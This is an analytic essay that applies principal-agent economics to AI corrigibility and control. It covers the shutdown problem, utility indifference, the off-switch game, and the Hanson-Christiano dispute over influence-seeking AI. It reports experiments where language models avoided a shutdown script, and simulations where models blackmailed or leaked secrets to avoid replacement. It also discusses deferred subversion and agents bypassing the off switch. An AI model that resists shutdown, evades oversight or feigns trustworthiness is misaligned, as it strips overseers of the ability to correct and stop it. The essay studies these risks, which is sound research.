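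In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked who should control a company when its manager has no money and an investor funds it. Suppose the manager gets enjoyment worth 20 from running the company, which she cannot transfer to the investor. In a good year, the company is worth 100 if it carries on and 110 if the investor breaks it up. He would gain 10 from a break-up and she would lose 20, but she can't afford to pay him to keep the company going. In a bad year, the company is worth 40 if it carries on and 80 if he breaks it up. The manager would still resist a break-up, but his gain of 40 would exceed her loss of 20. The best arrangement therefore gives her control in good years and him control in bad ones.

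Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found this pattern in venture capital contracts. Voting and board rights often depended on measures such as earnings or net worth. The investor took full control if the company did badly and gave up most control rights if it did very well. Control moved because of an event that both sides could verify, whether or not the manager had broken a promise. A developer could similarly arrange for people to take over from an AI system whenever a measured condition is met, without having to show that the system has misbehaved.

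The holder of a control right may still have little influence over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate too, and she can always overrule him. Let *B* be her profit from the project she would like best, and let *α* be the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite. If she learns the facts with probability *E* and he learns them with probability *e*, her expected profit before the cost of her own research is

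*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6, *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. When the principal knows nothing, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because his project is worth 60 to her on average and one she picked blindly might be a disaster. Her expected profit is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2, and the agent gets his way 72% of the time even though he has no right to decide.

She could investigate more, but the agent would have less reason to do his research, since she would overrule him more often. If *E* rises to 0.5 and *e* falls to 0.3, her expected profit drops to 59. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a good organisation leaves its bosses somewhat overloaded. The same arithmetic applies to a person who supervises an AI system that knows more than she does. She can switch the system off, but it makes most of the decisions. It makes sense for her to approve its proposals only if *α* is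 positive, meaning that what the system prefers is good for her on average.

### The shutdown problem

Hart's plant owner can dismiss a manager who disobeys her. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a machine that might prevent its own dismissal. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because the agent will achieve less of that goal once it is switched off. A sufficiently capable agent could disable its shutdown button, talk people out of pressing it or build another agent without one.

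They studied an agent that maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The programmers have a first attempt at their own goals, *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
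3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues *U*ₙ.

The obvious method, using *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does, gives the agent a reason to influence whether people press it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If people are about to press the button, the agent will sacrifice up to 6 units of utility to stop them. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent will prefer that people press the button and may do something alarming to make sure they do.

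Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson think an agent of the second kind could be useful. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control and reached its off-button, it would press the button rather than harm anyone. They accept that such a system would have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off, but argue that this problem is not so serious. Their argument is most convincing when the system can reach the button more easily than it can frighten the people who guard it.

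Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They preferred a design that gives the agent no reason to look for such methods.

### Compensation for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) suggested a way to remove an AI's reason to resist being switched off. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. If the AI valued being destroyed exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would not bother to take control of the detonator. Arranging this would require only the ability to adjust the AI's utility function, not an understanding of its goals.

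In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that takes action *a* and then sees someone press the button receives *U*ₛ plus a correction:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*]

Here E is the expected value. In the earlier example the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction works like severance pay that exactly replaces the salary a dismissed manager would have earned. The agent will not give up anything to prevent or cause the press. It also shuts down properly afterwards, because the correction is fixed by then and its remaining choices differ only in *U*ₛ.

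The scheme fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button would reduce normal utility by 0.01, while machines that didn't respond would lower the value of a shutdown by 100. If the agent makes machines that don't respond, the correction rises by 100 and cancels that loss. The agent then expects a utility of 10 either way, compared with 9.99 if it had made the machines respond, so it leaves them without a working switch.

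A second failure is that the correction gives the agent a reason to have the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected value when the button is unpressed becomes 10, and the correction guarantees it the same 10 after tails. It therefore builds the arm. Similarly, a manager whose severance pay equalled the average earnings of managers who had kept their jobs would have reason to get herself dismissed in every bad year.

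Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about conditional probabilities might fix the second failure. They were less hopeful about the first, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. A later version by Armstrong avoids the problem with the machines, but its agents still act as though they held false beliefs, so they accept bad gambles.

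### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that has a reason to value its off switch. The agent is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are, so her decision whether to press the switch gives it information it needs about them.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and only she knows which. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The agent therefore does best to let her keep control of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human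 is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds the 2 from acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so *e* must be below 0.05. In general, an agent that believes the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, defers only if the human's chance of error, *e*, is below 1 − *p*, the agent's own chance of error if it acts without asking.

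In the paper, the human's error rate depends on how much is at stake. One rate is enough here because a wrong choice always loses 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is roughly right, while the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

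A designer could try to preserve the switch by making the agent less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this would leave the user worse off. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time and she errs 20% of the time. An agent with accurate beliefs acts without asking, and she gets 9 on average. An agent that believes the action is good only 60% of the time asks her, and she gets 7.5. In simulations the loss grew faster when the agent had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in their game. If the agent had another way to learn what she wants, it might disable the switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

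The result also requires the programmers to describe the agent's uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey. If the programmers overlook the possibility that the action is harmful, the agent expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10*e* from asking, so it treats every press of the switch as a human mistake. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better while resisting attempts to stop it from drugging people.

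In the off-switch game, the principal's preferences are hidden from the agent. This reverses the usual problem of hidden information, in which the agent knows something the principal does not, as the house builder knew his own costs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, models this in the standard economic form, in which chance determines the action's value and only the human sees it.

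### When the agent also has private information

The human in the original game knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption while keeping an agent that shares the human's goals completely. In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to suit the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

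| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **User has 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **User has 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0 she expects −1 from running it and refuses. With version 2.0 she expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that any question concerns new code, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant with no aims of its own therefore does best by bypassing the switch half the time.

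Garber and colleagues proved that the agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the agent can end up deferring less when the human knows more. In a variant with three system versions, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number gets the best result, an average of 1, if the assistant always asks. If she sees the whole number, the best result rises to 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without asking, because her extra knowledge is most useful when she can be sure that every question concerns the other type.

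In the file example, an honest message would help more than either policy. If the assistant told the user which code it had, she could run it only on the right system, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, although a more limited channel can make it defer less often. The assistant loses nothing by being honest in this game because both players want the same result. Someone supervising a real system may not know whether it wants the same result she does, and if it runs code without asking her, she cannot tell whether it was being helpful or evasive.

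### Writing deference into the preferences

The reasoning behind the off-switch game weakens as the agent becomes more certain of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of both its goal and its competence, and so sees no value in human correction. Even if its goal is human welfare, correctly specified, it has a reason to reduce the chance that anyone will use the override. Harming humanity would defeat its purpose, but it could make itself indispensable or influence the people in charge. If a hundred people hold the override and the goal adds up the welfare of billions, any harm to the hundred counts for very little. They would keep formal authority but lose real authority, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, except that the agent would have caused this deliberately.

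Aran Nayebi's solution, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), is to make deference one of the agent's own goals and give it priority. The agent gets five scores, in descending order of weight, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task. In a single round of the off-switch game, waiting for the human scores +1 on deference, and acting alone or shutting itself down scores −1. Deference has so much weight that no possible gain on the other scores can make up for the difference. The agent therefore always waits, however sure it is and however often the human errs.

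In the worked example with a 95% chance of success and a 20% error rate, Nayebi's agent would wait, and the user would get 7.5 instead of 9. The agent would do better with the files, because it would ask every time and could truthfully say which code it had. Nayebi also proved that obedience does not guarantee good results. The human benefits on average if shutting down is not itself harmful on average and if she is vigilant, meaning that she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to do worse than a shutdown. A supervisor who approves everything is not vigilant, so this guarantee does not cover her.

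The single-round theorem follows almost directly from the size of the weights, so most of the difficulty is in measuring truthfulness, reversibility and the other scored properties. Nayebi proved that small errors in the learned scores lead to only a small probability of failure, and extended the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. But the single-round bound assumes that the scores are nearly right in every situation, including those that never arose in training.

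*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under six conditions, most of them standard in decision theory, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thornley proposed building agents that have no preference either way. They would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so they could prefer collecting three coins in five minutes to collecting two in five minutes, but would have no preference between a five-minute run and a ten-minute one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer run as soon as someone added a coin to it, whereas Thornley's agent still would not prefer it.

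Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever run they had. David Thorstad objects that this randomness lowers performance. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers 99, an ordinary agent takes the 99, while one that picks a run at random averages 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An owner could avoid some of the loss by setting the length of the run herself, so that the system never has to choose.

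Thorstad also doubts the theorem shows that shutdown is difficult when it matters most. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running and still stop when someone asks, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about what people want. This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes directly from the theorem to catastrophe. But such an agent stops only if it already gives enough weight to human wishes, and the programmers wanted a switch in case they had failed to build an agent that does.

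The experiments that Thorstad reviews do not settle the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above everything else lowered its rate to 2%. Two researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was necessary. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. The tests used 2025 models and involved no serious harm, so they are weak evidence about how newer systems would behave when more is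 at stake.

### Enforceable rights and given preferences

Much of this work draws on economics, and alignment researchers who ignored the field would have had to prove some of the same results again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their human and robot to a company and an employee with an incomplete contract. Their main theorem is a version of a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never hurts someone who uses it properly. Garber and colleagues take their central theorem on the value of information from a 2010 paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and they model messages between the players as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel did in *Econometrica* in 1982.

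Enforcement is a larger difference. If the owner of the power plant dismisses the mine's manager, a court will support her, and he cannot stop her by changing the locks. Economists have also studied weaker forms of control. Hart describes a model in which a manager can take a company's cash, and the investor is protected by the threat to seize and sell the company's assets. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority always stays with the boss, because she can overturn any decision she has delegated. In both cases, the investor or boss keeps a last resort that the agent can't remove. An AI system that disables its off switch removes that last resort. A company's legal rights over its software are more complete than its rights over any employee, but they are useless if the company cannot physically stop the software.

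The reply that the two fields ask different questions is strongest on preferences. Soares and colleagues, Nayebi and Thornley all ask what an agent should want, while Hart and most of the economists in this field ask who should control an agent whose preferences are already fixed. Economists can answer that they know preferences can change. Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as given, but they note that an employer might raise it through recruitment, training, career design or rules that limit what subordinates may do. Their model can easily include this by adding preferences to the things the designer can choose, which leaves the designer's question the same. In the earlier example, raising *α* from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 14.4 to the principal's expected profit, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for training that achieves it.

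That answer is correct but incomplete, because raising *α* does not solve the shutdown problem. A higher *α* makes the agent agree with its principal more often about which project to choose, but it does not make the agent willing to be overruled when they disagree, or ensure that any agents it builds will be willing. The off-switch game suggests that better agreement can make the problem worse, because an agent that is right 95% of the time, and knows it, has less reason to defer than one that is right 60% of the time. An employer can ignore this effect because her right to overrule does not depend on the employee's consent. Aghion and Tirole mention training only in a footnote, and none of the economic models described here includes a preference about the control right itself.

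Alignment researchers tend to assume more power over preferences than developers have. Armstrong's method requires access to the agent's utility function, but a language model has no utility function that its developers can read and edit. They can only train the model and test what it does. A business that rents the model usually cannot train it. The business has to take the model's preferences as given, as economists do, and decide in advance who may stop the system, what events will shift control back to people, and how it would operate without the system.

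## The dispute over whether agency theory bears on AI risk

Economists developed agency theory to find good contracts, but in 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used it to make a forecast about AI. He argued that if an AI catastrophe would be a failure of delegation, decades of research on delegation gave no reason to expect one. In response, alignment researchers debated whether the assumptions behind the economic models would hold for AI.

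### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a catastrophe in two parts. In the first, machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to build a system that persuades someone than one that helps her find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI takes over more decisions, companies, police forces and legislatures pursue easily measured goals with growing skill. A police force might cut complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice these problems and correct the measures, but eventually this work also becomes too complicated for them, and machines take it over.

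In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. They do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy only teaches them to seem trustworthy. The influence-seeking systems stay useful until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover if many systems fail at once. Then they stop cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions.

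In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treated Christiano's whole scenario as an agency problem. Agents who can hide what they know and do may earn more than the job costs them, an excess economists call an *agency rent*. Hanson thought that these rents, and the value lost through imperfect delegation, probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. More capable AI systems would then collect larger rents, but people would gain more too. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before.

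Hanson knew of no research on agency showing that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when few others could do the job and when agents can coordinate. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents earn only modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would on average do worse with cleverer ones. He argued that anyone who thought AI was different had to explain why. He also thought it too early to work on the problem, since nobody knew the details of powerful AI. That objection is weaker now that people delegate work to AI agents every day.

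### Where an agency rent comes from

Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% of the time if he does not. Hard work costs him 10. He has no savings, so the principal can never pay him less than zero. If she could watch him, she would pay him 10 for working hard and nothing otherwise, and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average.

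She sees only whether the project succeeds, so she has to offer a bonus, *b*, for success. He works hard only if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

which means that *b* must be at least 25. His pay then averages 20, although the work costs him only 10, and she keeps 60. The other 10 is his agency rent. She could take it back by fining him for failure, but he has nothing to pay a fine with.

Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose an inspector catches a lazy agent with some probability and cancels his bonus:

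| Chance of catching a lazy agent | Smallest bonus that works | Agent's average pay | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 12.50 | 10 | 0 |

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in paying for AI. The agent chooses which model to run, which the principal cannot see, and the principal checks the results with a set of tests. More informative tests lowered the agent's rent but cost more to carry out.

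Competition does not necessarily remove the rent. If a rival offered to do the project for a bonus of 20, he would gain 6 from working hard and 8 from being lazy, so the principal would turn him down. To reduce the rent, she would need someone who minds the work less, is easier to watch or can pay for the job in advance.

Value can also be lost without anyone collecting a rent. If success is worth only 40, hard work adds 16 to the average result and costs 10, for a net gain of 6. But the principal would keep 32 − 20 = 12 if she paid the bonus, compared with 16 if she paid nothing and let the agent be lazy. She therefore pays nothing, and the gain of 6 is lost. Hanson called losses of this kind agency failure.

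The example also supports his claim about scale. If every amount in the original project is ten times as large, the agent's rent rises to 100 and the principal's profit to 600. However big the project, she does at least as well as she would without him, because she could have declined to hire him. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this follows from assuming a rational principal. If the model assumes she never makes a mistake about whether to delegate, delegating can't leave her worse off in it, so its failure to predict a catastrophe is little evidence that one couldn't happen.

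### Advisers who depose the monarch

Replying to Hanson, Christiano similarly pointed out that the economic models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. He expected a gap in intelligence to cause the same trouble as a gap in information, since economists often model something a principal could not work out as something she does not know. In his version of the child monarch example, the child loses when the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, because she must hand more and more decisions to her own advisers to keep up.

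Hanson answered that only certain information causes agency problems, such as what an agent knows about his own ability and effort, and that he saw no reason for cleverer agents to have much more of it. He added that economists had modelled limited principals with fully rational agents and had not found huge rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson sent a link to a literature search and later three papers. The commenter reported that in all three the principal was either fully rational or no more limited than the agent, which left Hanson's most relevant evidence without a source.

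Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed compensating an AI for being switched off, used the child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* to argue that agents betray their principals completely "when they can get away with it". Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. The regent Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old King Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Economists mostly study places where institutions punish flagrant betrayal, so Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI systems. Armstrong doubted that people could count on such restraint but thought the question needed separate study.

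One commenter pointed out that a list of deposed child rulers proves little about cleverness, because it leaves out the children whose advisers stayed loyal. A fairer test would compare how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers. If the rates were the same, a wider gap in ability would not seem to make betrayal more likely. Hanson similarly replied that a few examples do not show that cleverer agents are worse on average, and that plenty of agency research does not assume enforceable contracts.

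But another commenter thought Christiano feared that at least one powerful system would turn dangerous. If each of a thousand systems independently has a one in a thousand chance of betraying its owner, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If one betrayal were enough to cause a disaster, Hanson's evidence about typical agents could be correct and still be little reassurance.

### Carlier and Davidson's search

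In February 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a review of whether the economic research counted against Christiano's scenario. They also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than people and single-mindedly pursues a badly specified goal.

They looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, asked several contract theorists for help, and found two papers. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that most questions in the field call for a limited agent instead, and economists have often studied customers who make mistakes when they deal with a more capable firm. The review did not describe the search, so readers could not easily check what it had missed. But Hanson's critics had also looked for such models without success, and he had not produced any.

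Carlier and Davidson considered this the most serious obstacle to applying agency theory to AI risk. The next was that the models are brittle, so a small change in assumptions can completely change the answer. Suppose a project can have a bad, middling or good result. A lazy agent gets the middling result two times in three and each of the others one time in six, while a hardworking agent gets each result one time in three. Both the bad and the good result are then signs of hard work, so if the agent dislikes risk, the best contract pays him the same for either and less for the middling one. Assuming that the modest rents in existing models apply to AI in general would be as unwise as recommending this contract to employers in general.

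The older scenario depends on an action the principal has not thought of. Suppose the agent in the original project can also fake a success, which costs him 2 and the principal 500. She doesn't know this is possible, so she offers the usual bonus of 25. He gains 23 by faking and only 10 by working hard, so he fakes, and she loses 525. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that economists may have paid little attention to such conclusions because they follow so immediately from the assumptions. He warned against reading the research as proof that incentives cannot go wrong in this way. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do.

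Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that anyone would learn much by adding unknown actions to the models. Hanson disagreed, arguing that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do and that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful. Carroll's theorem on fixed shares is a point in Hanson's favour, since Carroll derived a surprising conclusion from a principal's ignorance of the agent's actions. But an unknown action in Carroll's model can at worst produce nothing. It can't cause damage, so the theorem does not cover the accidents that worry alignment researchers.

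The faked success also shows why rents are too narrow a measure of what can go wrong, since the agent gains 23 while the principal loses 525. Carlier and Davidson had a different problem in mind, that the worst losses may come after the job is over. An agency model counts only a worker's wages, even if she spends them on a gun and later shoots her employer.

They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said no. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would then have a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could still lose most of their influence over the future while growing wealthier. In the original project, the principal gains 60 and the agent gains 10, and Christiano is concerned about what the agents eventually do with the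 10 that each gains.

Hanson thought that this changed the subject. He read the essay as being about machines that appear to help people while manipulating them, which is an agency problem, whereas the fear that machines will become richer than people is much older. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the essay's wording made Hanson's reading reasonable. Christiano's clarification answers the complaint about implausibly large rents. But his scenario then depends much more on a later struggle for influence, and agency theory provides no evidence about how likely that struggle is or who would win it.

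Carlier and Davidson gave Armstrong's point about enforcement less weight than he did. They expected contracts to be enforceable while AI systems were about as clever as people, or if other powerful systems did the enforcing, though somebody would then have to check those systems. They also reported Ben Garfinkel's argument that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to their agreements. A commenter replied that this was debatable and assumed much of what was in dispute. Garfinkel's argument is weakest in the case Christiano described, where the systems keep their agreements until it is too late to stop using them.

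Another commenter thought that legal contracts were the wrong comparison because people would delegate to an AI system by setting its motivation, and the system would then enforce that "contract" on itself. This solves the enforcement problem only by assuming that developers can give the system the motivation they intended.

Despite their doubts, Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help estimate the size of AI rents. Rents should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. They might fall because copying a program is much easier than training another worker, which increases competition. But copies with the same costs and opportunities to be lazy would each need the bonus of 25, so adding copies would not lower rents by itself. Researchers would also have to work out which systems can keep a rent, since a system that is switched off after every task may have no way to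 save.

Hanson complained that they had overstated his position. He said he had never called the research strong evidence against a catastrophe, and had argued only that the burden of argument lay with those who thought AI was a special case. He added that critics can accuse any theory of resting on doubtful assumptions. That is true, but these criticisms were more specific. The dispute was about agents who are smarter than their principals and can do things their principals have not imagined, and the standard models leave out both features.

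### The charge of reinvention in 2026

The idea that AI researchers are neglecting an existing theory has returned as companies deploy AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the difficulties with these agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, go further, arguing that AI researchers have invented new names for things economists had already defined.

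Rauba and colleagues' main case is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its principal does not share. Researchers call it "covert subversion" when a system is already acting against its principal and hiding it, and "deferred subversion" when a system behaves well for now to win trust that it can exploit later. Rauba and colleagues consider both labels unnecessary because they see the first as hidden action and the second as hidden information about the agent's type.

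The case for applying agency theory to AI is most convincing on why AI agents have private information. When one AI system divides a job among several others, each of them reads material and does intermediate work that the supervising system never sees. Checking everything would take so much effort that there would be little point in delegating. The evidence that agents' aims conflict with their principals' aims is weaker. It includes simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The simulations show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

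The economic terms also fit AI systems less neatly than the argument implies. Hidden information matters before the parties sign a contract and hidden action matters afterwards, but an AI system doesn't sign a contract. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that "contract" is poorly defined here and propose treating a system's public release as the signing. Under that definition, a system that behaves well for months after release to gain more access would count as hidden action, although "deferred subversion" describes it better.

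In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the same framework to argue that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Misalignment can come from a badly chosen objective, from information that people lack about the system, or from disagreement among the people it affects. Predictive policing software can have all three problems. It is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. It can therefore keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents have little chance to inspect or correct it. Better engineering would not settle whether the software should serve the police department or the residents.

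LaCroix considers more than one human principal, which the exchange between Hanson and Christiano mostly did not. But his framework classifies failures without predicting how large they will be, and he thinks nobody can measure misalignment precisely when the objectives are complex. The framework therefore would not have settled whether AI rents will be modest or ruinous.

LaCroix also disagrees with Rauba and colleagues about the agent itself. LaCroix holds that AI systems have no values of their own and pursue only the objectives people program into them, so conflict arises because those objectives are incomplete. Rauba and colleagues think that training can give a system goals that nobody chose, as Christiano feared. Both papers use the terms "principal", "agent" and "hidden information", but a developer would look for gaps in the programmed objectives on LaCroix's account and for unintended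 goals learned in training on Rauba and colleagues' account.

Several other recent works separate the language of agency theory from its assumption of conflicting interests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the vocabulary of delegation "transfers cleanly" to AI, but distinguishes it from the assumption that the agent has interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes losses that can occur without a conflict of interest, as when an agent relies on a seller's web page that its user never saw and would not have trusted. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that recommends more expensive products to users it takes to be wealthy, but does not assume that the assistant has intentions or even a utility function. If it has neither, a bonus of 25 gives it no incentive, and the calculation of the agency rent does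 not apply.

### When the results come with the words

Like Carroll's guarantee, the calculation does apply when the agent is the company that supplies the AI. A court can enforce the contract, and the company's hidden choices, such as running a cheaper model than it promised, are fairly easy to list, so an economist's advice about bonuses and inspections applies with few changes.

Classifying deferred subversion as hidden information is less helpful, because the usual remedies rely on something that is harder or more expensive for dishonest agents than for honest ones. Rauba and colleagues mention the warranty on a used car. Suppose buyers will pay 500 more for a car with a warranty. An owner who expects repairs to cost 100 will offer one, but an owner who expects them to cost 1,000 won't, so buyers can tell the good cars from the bad. A safety test works this way only if it is harder for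 a misaligned system to pass than for an aligned one. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario understand what the testers want and can supply it, so passing would be very weak evidence that a system is aligned.

Mechanism design can still show how large a reward a misaligned system would need to reveal its aims. Suppose the system values being released at 100, expects to pass the developer's tests nine times in ten, and gets nothing if it fails. It has no reason to reveal its aims unless the reward is worth at least 90 to it. Better tests reduce the required reward, which drops to 50 if the system expects to be caught half the time. The developer must also keep aligned systems from falsely confessing to collect the reward. Rauba and colleagues leave open what such a contract would look like. A developer would need to have something the system wants, and if it wants influence,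 granting that could be as dangerous as releasing the system.

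## Setting limits on an agent whose aims and abilities are unknown

A developer who has nothing safe to offer an AI system can still restrict what it may do. Economists have studied such restrictions since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström, who later built the multitask model with Milgrom, asked how a principal should control an agent if payments are impossible. In Holmström's dissertation and in *On The Theory of Delegation*, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, and he has a *bias*, meaning that his preferred action lies some distance from hers. She can only choose which actions to permit, and he then takes the permitted action he likes best.

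*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used this model to explain limits on managers' budgets, regulatory price caps and tariff ceilings in trade deals. A spending limit or a list of permitted tools for an AI agent is the same kind of restriction.

### One cap for one biased agent

Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent learns what it is. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the right one. The agent always wants to spend 0.25 more than the right budget.

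With full discretion he overspends by 0.25 every time, and she loses 0.25², or 1/16. If she fixes the budget at 0.5, she loses 1/12 on average. She does better than either by letting him choose any budget up to 0.75. When the right budget is below 0.5, he overspends by 0.25, which adds 1/32 to her average loss. When it is above 0.5, he spends 0.75, which adds 1/96, for a total of 1/24.

The best cap is 0.75 because the agent hits it when the right budget is between 0.5 and 1, and those budgets average 0.75. For any bias *b* up to one half, the same reasoning gives a cap of 1 − *b* and a loss of

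*b*² − (4/3)*b*³

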